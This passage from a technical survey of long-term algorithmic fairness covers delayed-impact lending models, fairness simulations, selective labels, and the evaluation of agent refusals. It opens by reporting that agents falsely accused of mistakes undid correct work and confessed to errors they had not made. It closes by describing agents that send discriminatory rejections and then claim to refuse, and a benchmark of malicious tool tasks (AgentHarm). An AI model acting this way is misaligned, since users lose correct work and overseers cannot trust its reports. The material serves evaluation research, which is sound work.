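For irreversible actions, a rule based on the action itself can help without any forecast of failure. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how agents respond when users falsely accuse them of mistakes. The agents often undid correct work. Software that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time reduced this over-correction by about 72%, though the agents still often confessed to mistakes they had not made.

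## Fair lending when a loan changes the borrower's credit score

Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. A fairness rule that makes a bank lend more to a disadvantaged group can therefore lower that group's average score if too many of the extra borrowers default. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) worked out when this happens under demographic parity (equal approval rates in both groups) and under equal opportunity (equal approval rates among people who would repay).

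### A model with one round of loans

The population consists of a disadvantaged group A and an advantaged group B, with shares $g_A$ and $g_B$. Everyone has a credit score $x$, and $p_j(x)$ is the share of group $j$ with that score. A person with score $x$ repays a loan with probability $\rho(x)$, regardless of group. The bank's policy $\pi_j(x)$ is its probability of lending to a member of group $j$ with score $x$.

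The bank's expected profit on a loan and the expected change in the borrower's score both depend on the chance of repayment:

$$u(x)=u_+\,\rho(x)+u_-\,(1-\rho(x)),\qquad \Delta(x)=c_+\,\rho(x)+c_-\,(1-\rho(x)).$$

A repaid loan earns the bank $u_+$ and adds $c_+$ points to the borrower's score. The negative numbers $u_-$ and $c_-$ are the bank's loss and the borrower's lost points after a default. People whom the bank refuses keep their score, so the mean score of group $j$ changes by

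$$\Delta\mu_j=\sum_x p_j(x)\,\pi_j(x)\,\Delta(x).$$

The bank maximises its total profit, either without constraint or subject to one of the two fairness criteria. Liu and colleagues prove that, if a loan's profit and the change it makes to the borrower's score both rise with that score, the bank should lend to the highest scorers in a group first. For any given number of loans to the group, this gives the bank the most profit and the group the highest mean score.

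### The outcome curve

Suppose repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and a default removes 150, and the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. A borrower's score then rises on average if the probability of repayment is above 2/3, but the bank makes a profit on average only if it is above 4/5. Group A has 100 members. The last column is in units of the profit on one repaid loan.

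| Members of A | Chance of repayment | Expected score change | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.85 | +41.25 | +0.25 |
| 30 | 0.70 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 40 | 0.50 | −37.5 | −1.5 |

Lending to the first 30 raises the mean score of the whole group by $0.3\times41.25=12.4$ points. Lending to the first 60 raises it by 14.6 points, and lending to the first 90 raises it by 3.4. Lending to all 100 lowers it by 0.4.

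A group's *outcome curve* plots these changes against the share of the group that gets a loan. It bends downwards throughout because each additional borrower has a lower score than the last and so adds less to the mean. Lending causes *improvement* where the curve is above zero and *active harm* where it is below. In this example, active harm occurs when more than 99% of the group gets a loan.

Liu and colleagues also compare each lending rate with the rate a bank would choose if it only maximised profit. Here that bank lends to the first 30, which raises the mean by 12.4 points. Any rate between 30% and 66% raises it by more. Outside that range the group suffers *relative harm*, meaning it does worse than it would under the profit-maximising bank. At a rate of 90% the mean still rises, but the group suffers relative harm.

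Profit maximisation alone can't cause active harm in this example, because every loan that is profitable on average also raises the borrower's expected score. Liu and colleagues prove the same result for any case in which $u(x)>0$ implies $\Delta(x)>0$. They consider this assumption mild, because a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only interest when a borrower repays. It may not hold for a lender that charges high interest rates or has good collateral. If a default cost the bank only 0.8 times what a repaid loan earned, the bank would profit from lending to all 100 members of A, and their mean score would fall. The theorem also covers only the mean score. Even among the 30 best borrowers, four or five will probably default and lose 150 points each.

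### How demographic parity can require any of these rates

In group B, 90% of people repay with probability 0.95 and the other 10% with probability 0.85. Lending to any of them is profitable, so without a fairness rule the bank lends to everyone in B and to 30% of A.

Demographic parity forces it to choose one rate $\beta$ for both groups. Raising the rate slightly adds the next-best borrower from each group, with scores $x_A(\beta)$ and $x_B(\beta)$. This pays as long as

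$$g_A\,u(x_A(\beta))+g_B\,u(x_B(\beta))>0 .$$

Between 60% and 90%, for example, each new borrower in A loses the bank 1.5 on average and each new borrower in B earns it 0.75. The bank therefore goes on raising the rate if A is less than a third of the population. The same calculation for the other ranges gives:

| Group A's share of the population | Lending rate under parity | Change in A's mean score |
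|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | 30% | +12.4 |
| 33% to 60% | 60% | +14.6 |
| 14% to 33% | 90% | +3.4 |
| Below 14% | 100% | −0.4 |

Under demographic parity, the bank lends to the disadvantaged group, A, at a higher rate when A is smaller, because losses on a few people in A cost less than turning away many profitable customers in B. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if lending to A at the rate the bank prefers for B would lower A's mean score, then demographic parity causes active harm whenever A is a small enough share of the population. They also prove that, under fairly general conditions, parity is better for A than profit maximisation over some range of population shares.

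### When equal opportunity does better or worse

Equal opportunity can cause harm for the same reason, but it often requires fewer loans to the disadvantaged group than demographic parity does. In the example, the best 60% of A contains 70% of the group's repayers, while the best 60% of B contains only 61%. The bank can therefore reach the same share of repayers in both groups while lending to a smaller share of A than of B. If A is 13% of the population, the bank lends to 88% of A under equal opportunity, which raises the mean by 4.1 points, and to all of A under demographic parity, which lowers the mean by 0.4 points.

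Liu and colleagues prove this advantage when the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score and the two groups' score distributions have the same shape, with A's shifted downwards. If lending to everyone above A's average score would raise that average, then for some population shares parity causes active harm while equal opportunity causes improvement. Equal opportunity also causes improvement wherever parity does.

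With other distributions, equal opportunity can be worse than no fairness rule. Suppose that 40 of 100 people in A repay with probability 0.95 and the other 60 with probability 0.05, while in B 60 repay with probability 0.85 and 40 with probability 0.70. A profit-maximising bank lends to 40% of A and 60% of B, so loans go to 93% of the people in A who would repay but only 65% of those in B. If the groups are equally large, the most profitable way to equalise these rates is to cut lending in A to 28%, which reduces the rise in A's mean score from 25.5 points to 17.8. Demographic parity never cuts lending to the group that would otherwise get loans at the lower rate. But Liu and colleagues also found cases in which parity causes improvement and equal opportunity causes harm, so neither criterion is always better for the disadvantaged group.

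### The 2003 credit scores

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. They compared white and Black consumers, using population shares of 82% and 18%, and estimated each group's repayment rate at every score. They counted a person as having defaulted if that person fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. As in the example, a repayment raised the borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowered it by 150.

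When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the mean score of the Black group. Profit maximisation and equal opportunity both raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent more cautiously and none of the three policies caused active harm.

The score distributions and repayment rates are real, but the changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions that strongly affect the result. If a default removed 100 points instead of 150 in the constructed example, lending to all 100 members of A would *raise* their mean by 16.4 points, more than the 14.6 points from profit maximisation. The FICO experiment therefore shows that parity could plausibly harm Black borrowers, but not that it would have done so in 2003. The repayment rates are also based on whether people fell behind on any account, which is not the same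 as failing to repay a new loan.

The case for fairness criteria is stronger if the bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay. Liu and colleagues prove that underestimating A's scores reduces lending to A under profit maximisation and demographic parity, and under equal opportunity if the errors meet a further condition. Suppose the bank in the example underestimates every repayment probability in A by ten percentage points. If it only maximises profit, it lends to nobody in A, and the group loses its gain of 12.4 points. If A is 30% of the population, parity now leads the bank to lend to 60% of A instead of 90%, so A's mean score rises by 14.6 points instead of 3.4.

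### What if refusal does harm?

The model leaves the scores of refused applicants unchanged. Liu and colleagues say that a rejected application may lower a person's score, but only slightly compared with a default. They add that wrongful refusals still appear in the model as a growing gap between the groups. In the example, a profit-maximising bank raises B's mean by 61.5 points and A's by 12.4, so the gap widens by about 49 points although neither group suffers active harm.

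They also show how to include a direct cost of refusal. If $\Delta_p(x)$ is the expected change for someone who gets a loan and $\Delta_n(x)$ the change for someone who doesn't,

$$\Delta\mu_j=\sum_x p_j(x)\bigl[\pi_j(x)\,\Delta_p(x)+(1-\pi_j(x))\,\Delta_n(x)\bigr].$$

Their theorems carry over if $\Delta_p-\Delta_n$ rises with the score and profit maximisation still doesn't lower A's mean. The second condition is easy to violate. The next table shows the change in A's mean score in the example for three costs of refusal.

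| Share of A that gets a loan | Refusal costs nothing | Refusal costs 20 points | Refusal costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +12.4 | −1.6 | −22.6 |
| 60% | +14.6 | +6.6 | −5.4 |
| 90% | +3.4 | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| 100% | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

If a refusal counts as a loss of 20 points, profit maximisation causes active harm but lending to 90% does not. If it counts as a loss of 50 points, lending to everyone is the least harmful of the four policies. Fifty points may be too large a drop in a credit score, but *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi et al.) uses that figure in its own simulations with the 2003 data. A refusal can also do damage that doesn't show up in a credit score, for example if someone has to turn down a training course.

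### What if the borrowers come back?

Liu and colleagues study a single round of lending because the designers of a lending system usually know when they will next evaluate and perhaps redesign it. They say the model can be applied repeatedly, but over longer periods changes in the wider economy may matter more than the bank's decisions. Later researchers have simulated lending over many rounds.

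If borrowers return for even one more loan, a bank can gain by lending a little more than the first round justifies. Valdrighi and colleagues let borrowers' scores change after the first loan and then applied the same lending policy to the new scores. An applicant just below the bank's break-even point costs it almost nothing on average. If that applicant repays, their score rises and the next loan is more profitable. If they default, their score may fall far enough for the bank to refuse them next time.

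They tested policies that put a weight from 0 to 1 on reducing the refusal rate of whichever group the bank refused more often. With gains of 75 points and losses of 150, any weight below about 0.19 was a poor choice for both sides, because some fairer policy gave the bank a lower loss on the returning applicants without raising the worse-off group's refusal rate. At a weight of 0.19, the score Black applicants needed fell from about 655 to 580, while the threshold for white applicants stayed the same.

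The result depended on how the bank reduced unfairness. When the bank aimed for equal refusal rates, as in demographic parity, it also refused more white applicants. White applicants were the large majority, and the profit lost on them outweighed the gain from lending to more Black applicants. In this case, the bank did best when it gave fairness no weight.

The bank's choice of loss function also matters. In an extreme simulation, credit scores could fall after a default but never rise. Lending to more Black applicants made them less creditworthy on average, yet the bank's accuracy improved. The bank had previously refused many people who would have repaid. After these applicants borrowed and defaulted, fewer of them would repay another loan, so more of the bank's refusals were correct. As with the radiotherapy forecasts, the predictor's measured performance improved while outcomes worsened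 for the people it judged. A loss function that counted only the profits and losses on actual loans did not reward making applicants less creditworthy.

### Choosing the outcome directly

If the purpose of a fairness rule is to help group A, the bank could maximise A's mean score directly and limit what this costs in profit. Liu and colleagues propose

$$\max_{\pi_A}\ \Delta\mu_A(\pi_A)\quad\text{such that the loss of profit is less than }\delta .$$

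The solution is to lend to members of A in order of credit score, highest first, until the outcome curve peaks or the budget $\delta$ runs out. In the example, the curve peaks when the bank lends to 60% of A, which costs it 15 units of profit per 100 members. With a budget of 10 units, the bank could make 20 additional loans instead of 30, and A's mean score would rise by 13.9 points. Lending to all 100, as parity may require, would cost 75 units and lower the mean score.

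Unlike either fairness criterion, this rule does not depend on the size or scores of group B. That is an advantage if the aim is to raise A's scores, but a drawback if the aim is equality, because the rule does not limit the gap between the groups.

The rule also requires the bank to know $\Delta$, and a wrong estimate could put the bank on the wrong side of the peak. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach's value depends on an accurate model of outcomes, but they argue that a loan's effect on a score is at least easier to study than the influence of race or gender on every other variable, which some earlier work on causal fairness needed to model.

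### Limits on delayed impact without a known Δ

Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, replaced the formula for $\Delta$ with records of what happened after an earlier model's decisions. Their algorithm, ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), needs some measure $I$ of each person's later well-being, such as the savings rate two years after a loan application. The user sets a minimum $m$ for a group's average, for instance the average under the old model, and an acceptable probability $\delta$ of getting a model that falls short of it. ELF then works as follows:

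1. It splits the records in two and uses one part to train a candidate model that is accurate and seems likely to meet the limit.
2. In the other part, it reweights the recorded outcomes by importance sampling to estimate the candidate's impact.
3. It computes a lower confidence bound for the group's average from the mean $\bar I$ and standard deviation $s$ of the $n$ reweighted outcomes:

$$\bar I-t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

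4. If the bound is above $m$, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose the limit is "no fall in the mean credit score", $\delta=0.1$, and the reweighted score changes have a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 40. With 400 records, the lower bound on the mean change is 2.4 points, so the candidate passes. With 100 records, the lower bound is −0.2, so ELF returns no model, even though the estimated mean change is still 5 points.

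With only one decision per person, the weights vary far less than in the sepsis studies. Weber and colleagues prove that the probability that ELF returns a model violating the limit is below $\delta$, and that with enough data ELF will find an acceptable model if one exists.

They tested ELF on records of young people in the American foster-care system. The classifier predicted who would have a full-time job after leaving care, and the average impact on both Black and white youth had to be at least as good as under the old model. Over 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that broke either limit. Ordinary logistic regression and three methods that enforce criteria such as demographic parity always broke the limit for Black youth. The trade-off was lower accuracy when data were scarce. With 1,000 records, ELF was 83% accurate, compared with over 90% for the others. With 4,096 records, it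 returned a model in 91% of trials.

This was an easy test in one respect, because Weber and colleagues generated the impact artificially. Each person's impact was a weighted sum of the prediction (1 for a job, 0 for none) and random noise that did not depend on the model. The new model therefore met the limits if it predicted "job" at least as often as the old one in each group. ELF had to infer this from noisy data, whereas the competing methods were not given the limits. The experiment confirms that the statistical guarantee works, but it does not test a case like lending, where the same decision helps people who repay and hurts people who default.

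The guarantee has two conditions that a bank may find hard to meet. First, the world must not have changed since the bank collected its records, which Weber and colleagues recognise as a problem when the outcome takes years to appear. Second, the old model must have had some chance of making every decision the new one might make. The researchers point out that many classifiers give every label a non-zero probability, but that helps only if the bank drew its decisions at random from those probabilities. If it instead refused everyone with a score below 650, it has no record of how a loan affects someone with a score of 600.

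In *Beyond Prediction*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues later extended the method to other side effects of a model's decisions, such as political polarisation on social media. Their new algorithm, THEIA, can also require similar average effects across groups, or limit the effect on the worst-off people instead of the average. It tends to reject models that differ greatly from the old one, because large weights widen the confidence interval. This protects people from untested policies, but a bank with a very restrictive policy can loosen it only gradually.

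Measuring equal opportunity requires repayment records, which refused applicants don't have. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that an equal-opportunity gap computed only from accepted applicants is always zero, because everyone who repaid in that data got a loan. Limits on delayed impact don't require repayment records for refused applicants, because their savings rate can still be measured two years later.

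A bank can fill in the missing repayments with predictions, but errors in the predictions distort comparisons between groups. The profit-maximising bank in the example refuses 70% of A and nobody in B, and the true repayment rates are 66.5% for A and 94% for B. If the bank's predictions for the refused members of A are ten percentage points too low, the measured difference in repayment rates is 34.5 points instead of 27.5. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate such errors by reweighting previously accepted applicants to resemble the refused ones. Their algorithm encourages the bank to accept a wider range of people so that it has suitable cases to reweight. In partly simulated tests, it came close to the fairness and performance of a system that could see every applicant's true label.

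## Fairness over many rounds: simulated lending, inspection and admissions

A bank's earlier loans affect its later lending decisions, so a fairness rule tested in one round may work differently over a hundred. In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues simulated repeated decisions by a bank granting loans, an inspector choosing which sites to visit, and a college admitting applicants who can manipulate their scores.

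### A hundred rounds of lending

The lending simulation extends the one-round model of Liu, Dean and colleagues. The bank decides on one applicant at each step, and the same people may apply again with their changed scores (Srinivasan, 2020, *ML-fairness-gym*). One simulated bank maximises profit, while another must also satisfy equal opportunity at every step.

The equal-opportunity bank sometimes set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than the profit-maximising bank would have, and many of the extra borrowers defaulted. The gap in average credit scores between the groups was wider than under profit maximisation, a kind of harm that one round of the model is enough to predict. But the disadvantaged group also received many more loans over the whole simulation, so whether the policy helped them depends on whether one looks at credit scores or loans. Neither measures welfare completely,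 since a loan that ends in default can leave someone in debt but may also have paid for a training course.

The simulation also showed that equal opportunity at every step does not guarantee equal opportunity overall. Suppose each group has 100 people who would repay a loan in year 1, and the bank lends to 40 of them. In year 2, group B again has 100 such repayers, but earlier defaults have cut the number in the disadvantaged group A to 50. The bank now lends to 80% of repayers in each group. Over both years, 60% of the repayers in B got a loan (120 of 200), compared with 53% in A (80 of 150), because a larger share of A's repayers applied in year 1, when the bank was stricter. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears in the total.

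### Inspectors who see only where they look

In the inspection problem in *ML fairness gym* (Listik, 2020), an agent tries to discover as many harmful incidents as it can, but has too little attention to cover every site. An invented example shows how the first week can mislead. Two districts, North and South, each start with 10 incidents a week. An inspector has 10 visits a week, and each visit uncovers one incident if any remain. A district that gets at least five visits has one fewer incident the next week, and a district that gets none has one more.

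| | All visits to North | Five visits to each |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 10 found, 10 missed | 10 found, 10 missed |
| Week 6 | 5 found, 15 missed | 10 found, 0 missed |
| Six weeks in total | 45 found, 75 missed | 60 found, 30 missed |

The two policies do equally well in week 1, but an inspector who follows the records would keep going to North because the records contain no incidents from South. A fairness rule that gives every incident the same chance of discovery, wherever it happens, would require the even split, which in this example prevents most of the later misses. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, describe a similar loop in predictive policing: sending more police to an area leads to more reported incidents there, which then seem to justify sending more police.

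### Applicants who react

In the admissions problem, applicants can raise their scores at a cost. For example, a college might want to admit everyone whose true score is at least 70. Coaching can add up to 10 points for applicants in group B and up to 5 for those in the poorer group A, without making anyone better qualified. On records from before the coaching, a threshold of 70 is perfectly accurate. Once applicants get coaching, that threshold admits people from B with true scores as low as 60 and people from A with true scores as low as 65. Raising it to 80 makes admissions accurate for B but excludes applicants from A with true scores between 70 and 75. A threshold of 75 is accurate for A but too low for B, so no single threshold works for both groups.

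The extra points may also reflect real learning. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models applicants who, after a firm announces its rule, choose between manipulating their features and improving their qualifications. The admissions office sees a higher score either way, but only improvement makes next year's applicants better qualified.

People may also react to the decision itself. A NeurIPS 2020 paper, quoted in VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*, found that the same fairness constraint can have opposite effects in different settings. It helps if acceptance gives people a "leg-up", but may not if easier acceptance reduces their motivation. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, describes a simulation in which applicants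 who feel unjustly refused can stop applying, which distorts approval rates. For example, if a bank approves 50 of 100 applicants and 30 of those it refused never return, approving the same 50 people next year raises the approval rate from 50% to 71%.

### Four definitions for a sequence

Let $\Delta_t$ be the gap between two groups at step $t$, for instance in their approval rates. Researchers have proposed at least four ways to define fairness for a whole sequence of decisions:

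- The gap is small at every step: $|\Delta_t|\le\omega$ for all $t$.
- The gap is small over the run as a whole. Gohar and colleagues call this family cumulative group fairness. One version, *return parity*, requires the two groups' expected total rewards to differ by at most $\varepsilon$.
- The groups themselves become alike. Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, require equal distributions of features, such as credit scores, in the long run.
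- A better action is never less likely than a worse one. This rule, by Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017), doesn't mention groups. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best long-term reward achievable after action $a$ in state $s$, then $Q^*(s,a)>Q^*(s,a')$ requires $\pi(a\mid s)\ge\pi(a'\mid s)$.

A small example shows how the definitions differ. Each person is in a high or a low state. Groups A and B have 100 people each, and 20 people in A and 80 in B start in the high state. A loan to someone in the high state earns the bank 1. A loan to someone in the low state loses 1 on average but moves that person to the high state with probability 1/2. Nobody changes state otherwise. The table shows how four policies fare under each definition over ten rounds, using approval rates for the first two definitions.

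| The bank lends in each round to | Every step | Whole run | Groups converge | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 high-state people in each group | yes | yes | no | no |
| 20 high-state people, from A and B in turn | no | yes | no | no |
| everyone in the low state only | no | no | yes | no |
| everyone in the high state only | no | no | no | only near the end |

The policy in the top row approves 20% of both groups in every round, yet nobody in the low state gets the chance to move up. Lending only to people in the low state halves the gap between the groups each round, but in the first round it gives loans to 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

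The last row shows how much the rule of Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues depends on the horizon. With two rounds left, refusing a loan to someone in the low state is better for the bank, because the loan costs 1 and brings back 0.5 on average. With ten rounds left, lending is better, because a borrower who moves up early brings in profit for many rounds. Both comparisons use the bank's reward, so if that reward doesn't include harm to borrowers, the rule doesn't account for it.

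Sometimes a decision-maker must satisfy more than one definition of fairness. Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, point out that the law may require fairness in each decision, as the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act does. They measure short-term fairness by the effect of group membership on the current decision, and long-term fairness by its effect on a later decision through features that earlier decisions have shaped. Because short-term fairness does not repair past discrimination and long-term fairness allows bias in earlier decisions, they impose both as constraints, accepting that the two may conflict with each other and with profit.

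### When the bank sees only some repayments

Repayment records that exist only for accepted applicants are an example of *selective labels*. As the previous section explained, an equal-opportunity gap computed from them is always zero. A bank could also easily hide a gap in repayment rates by picking borrowers so that 90% repay in each group, whatever the rates among all applicants.

Valdrighi and colleagues, whose 2026 method fills in the missing repayments with predictions, also derive how prediction errors distort each measure. Let $r_i$ be the share of group $i$ that the bank refuses and $\epsilon_i$ the average prediction minus the true repayment rate among the people refused. The measured gap in repayment rates is then

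$$\tilde\Delta=\Delta+(r_1\epsilon_1-r_0\epsilon_0).$$

The errors for the two groups can cancel. If the bank refuses 60% of one group and underestimates them by 5 percentage points, and refuses 30% of the other and underestimates them by 10, the product of refusal rate and error is −0.03 for both groups, so the measured gap is correct. The true gap is guaranteed to be at most $\omega$ if the measured gap and the difference between the products are each at most $\omega/2$.

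For equal opportunity, the measured approval rate among repayers is the true rate multiplied by

$$1-\frac{r_i\epsilon_i}{\tilde\phi_i},$$

where $\tilde\phi_i$ is the group's repayment rate after the predictions have been filled in. Suppose 60 of 100 people would repay, and a bank lends to 30 of them and to 10 who would default. Its true approval rate among repayers is 50%. If it underestimates repayment by 10 points among the 60 people it refused, it counts only 54 repayers in all, and the measured rate rises to 56%. A bank that is too pessimistic about the people it turned away therefore looks fairer to that group than it is.

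The method estimates these errors from previously accepted applicants, each weighted by

$$w(x)\propto\frac{1-\pi_K(x)}{1-\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-\pi_k(x))},$$

the current chance of refusal divided by the chance of at least one acceptance under the $K$ policies so far. Pooling the policies keeps these weights moderate. If each of five policies accepts a certain kind of applicant with probability 0.1, the denominator is 0.41, compared with 0.1 for one policy alone. But if every policy refused such people with certainty, no weighting helps. Accepting a wider range of people at random, as the method encourages, may be acceptable for small loans, but in a bail hearing it would amount to deciding by coin toss.

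The theory also assumes that the recorded features capture everything that influenced both the decision and the repayment. It further assumes that the likelihood of repayment for people with the same features doesn't change over time, which would not hold in a recession.

### Calibration against equal error rates

Some definitions of fairness conflict within a single round, even when every label is visible. In 2017 papers, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, proved that when groups have different base rates, predictions cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates across groups, except in special cases.

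For probability scores the proof takes a few lines. Let $\mu$ be a group's repayment rate, $P$ the average score of its repayers and $N$ the average score of its defaulters. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its repayment rate, so

$$\mu=\mu P+(1-\mu)N,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mu(1-P)=(1-\mu)N .$$

If $P$ and $N$ are the same in both groups, the ratio $\mu/(1-\mu)$ must also be the same, unless $P=1$ and $N=0$. So the three conditions can all hold only if the groups repay at equal rates or the scores are perfect.

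Chouldechova's version concerns yes-or-no decisions. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, with 50 who would repay a loan in the first and 20 in the second. A bank approves 80% of the repayers in each group, and 80% of its borrowers in each group repay. It therefore lends to 40 repayers and 10 of the 50 defaulters in the first group, and to 16 repayers and 4 of the 80 defaulters in the second. A defaulter has a 20% chance of getting a loan in the first group and a 5% chance in the second. The bank could equalise these chances only by letting either the approval rate for repayers or the repayment rate among borrowers differ between the groups.

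Both proofs take the repayment rates as given. Valdrighi and colleagues, in their study of delayed costs, cite a finding by Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) that the effects of decisions can remove the incompatibility. One way is by changing the population until the base rates are equal. If a loan programme turned 30 of the 80 likely defaulters in the second group into repayers, both groups would have 50, and the same decisions could satisfy all three criteria. The theorem would still be true, but it would no longer apply because it assumes unequal rates. While the rates differ, the bank still has to choose which criterion to violate. Decisions can also drive base rates further apart, as the equal-opportunity bank's decisions did in the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues.

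### What fairness costs now and later

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, measure the cost of requiring the groups' mean scores to end up within $\alpha$ of each other. Their *price of fairness* is the largest share of profit that this rule can take away:

$$\text{PoF}=\max_{\text{cases}}\left(1-\frac{\text{best profit under the rule}}{\text{best profit without it}}\right).$$

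In a single round this can come arbitrarily close to 1 as $\alpha$ shrinks, even when the groups are almost identical. Suppose everyone in B scores 50, and so do 98% of people in A. Of the rest of A, half score 90 and half score 10, so the means are equal. If only people who score 90 are good borrowers, every profitable loan goes to A and raises its mean. A bank that must keep the means exactly equal and won't make loans that lose money and lower scores can't lend at all.

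Over many rounds, the cost of fairness can be small. In the two-state example, a bank that cares only about the current round lends to everyone in the high state and earns 100 per round, or 1,000 over ten rounds. A patient bank lends to everyone for seven rounds and then only to people in the high state. It earns nothing in the first round but about 1,600 in total, and Jabbari and Wang describe the early loss as a down payment. Its approval rates are equal for the first seven rounds, after which fewer than one person in each group remains in the low state.

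Nobody in the two-state example can fall back, and the paper's theorems need assumptions nearly as favourable. One theorem concerns scores that change after every loan. It assumes that:

- the bank never makes loans that both lose money and lower scores;
- group A (here the *advantaged* group) leads by more than $\beta$ points because of people whom loans would help;
- those people default with a probability of at most $\beta/(Nx_{\max})$, where $x_{\max}$ is the top score and $N$ a large constant;
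- each success cuts the risk of default by at least two thirds, and people with the top score never default.

If the lead is 10 points on a 100-point scale, the third condition requires a default risk below 10% even before dividing by $N$. The theorem then guarantees that the gap shrinks by at least $\beta/2$ and that the price of fairness approaches a value proportional to the default risk. But this value applies only if the rule tolerates a gap of at least $\beta$, so the theorem does not show that full equality has a low price of fairness.

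A second theorem shows that the price of fairness is zero with a probability of at least 99% if each person receives many loans before each change of score. For a horizon of 100 rounds, this means more than 90 loans if a success adds two points and a failure removes two. The remaining assumption is that a loan raises every person's expected score. Jabbari and Wang call this assumption mild, but it rules out the active harm found by Liu, Dean and colleagues.

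The experiments are more encouraging. In a simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, a policy that maximised expected score growth left a smaller gap between the groups and earned more in total than three alternatives, including one that maximised immediate profit. The chance of success rose linearly with the score, which violates the fourth condition. However, this test used artificial scores, and Jabbari and Wang used the real credit scores only to measure the cost in a single round.

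Even one further application can make lending near the break-even point worthwhile, as the previous section described, and Valdrighi and colleagues give a formula for the gain. Let $\bar c$ be the repayment probability at which the bank breaks even, $\alpha^+$ a break-even borrower's repayment probability after repaying one loan, and $c_{FP}$ the cost of a default. Lending to that borrower gains the bank, on the next application,

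$$c_{FP}(\alpha^+-\bar c).$$

If a default costs 5 and a repaid loan earns 1, then $\bar c=5/6$. A borrower whose repayment probability rises to 0.9 is worth $5\times(0.9-0.833)\approx0.33$. The gain is positive whenever repayment improves the score.

In their simulations with the 2003 credit scores, the case for fairness grew with the reward for repaying. When a repaid loan added 37.5 points, a fairer policy was better for both sides until the score that Black applicants needed had fallen from about 655 to 620. When it added 150 points, the same number that a default removed, the policy was better for both sides until the required score had fallen to 550. This comparison counts the bank's losses on returning applicants but not its earlier losses from lending to riskier people, whereas Jabbari and Wang add up profit over every round. The result also assumes that a given score always implies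 the same chance of repayment.

### Language-model agents that hire

A hiring agent based on a language model might search for candidates, read their CVs, write to some of them and rank those who reply. Gohar and colleagues trace research on long-term fairness back to such pipelines, in which one decision determines who faces the next. The studies in this section analysed mathematical models or simulated populations, and none measured group disparities in a language-model agent. Even those that used real credit scores had to assume how a loan changes a score. Their results show which feedback effects are possible, but an employer can't use them to estimate the size of a hiring agent's disparities.

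Small disparities at each step could add up. If equally qualified candidates have a 90% chance of passing each of four steps in one group and an 85% chance in another, about 66% of the first group and 52% of the second will pass all four. A common test for bias gives a model two CVs that differ only in the name, but this covers only one step. The agent may then search for different information about the two candidates or ask them different questions, so an evaluator has to run the whole process for each CV.

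One run per group is not enough, because an agent's choices vary by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 66% and 52% at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 210 independent runs per group. Repeated runs with the same CV or job advertisement are not fully independent, so the test also needs many different candidates and jobs. If many employers use the same model, a candidate whom one agent wrongly rejects may be rejected by the others as well. *MAFE* (Lazri, Nakra and colleagues, 2025) provides simulated environments for studying fairness with several decision-makers, but measuring this effect in hiring would require following the same candidates across employers.

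## Refusal: what a model declines in conversation and what it does with tools

Suppose an employer asks a model to find out which shortlisted candidates are pregnant and reject them. A chatbot can only answer in words, so if it declines, it has given no help, and an evaluator can mark the reply as a refusal. An agent would need four tool calls to carry out the request: open the shortlist, search the candidates' social media posts for signs of pregnancy, look up the email addresses of those who seem pregnant, and send them rejections.

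"Refused" and "complied" no longer cover everything that can happen. The agent may search the posts and decline only after collecting private information. It may send the rejections and then write that it can't take part in discrimination. Or it may be willing but fail to find the addresses, so nobody gets a rejection. The run in which it sent the rejections would count as a refusal if we labelled it by the agent's words, and the run in which it couldn't find the addresses would count as safe if we labelled it by the outcome.

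### Scoring harm and refusal separately

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment, and variants that bring the total to 440. Each task needs two to eight simulated tools. In one, the agent has to find a seller of fake passports and order one by email. The grading program checks whether the agent called all the necessary tools, called them in the right order, emailed the right address and asked for the passport. A run that meets only some of these criteria gets a partial *harm score*.

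A separate language-model judge decides whether the agent refused. It reads all the agent's messages, because a refusal sometimes comes after several tool calls. The judge can mistakenly record a refusal when an agent writes one between two harmful calls, but the harm score would still be high, which is one reason for keeping the two results separate.

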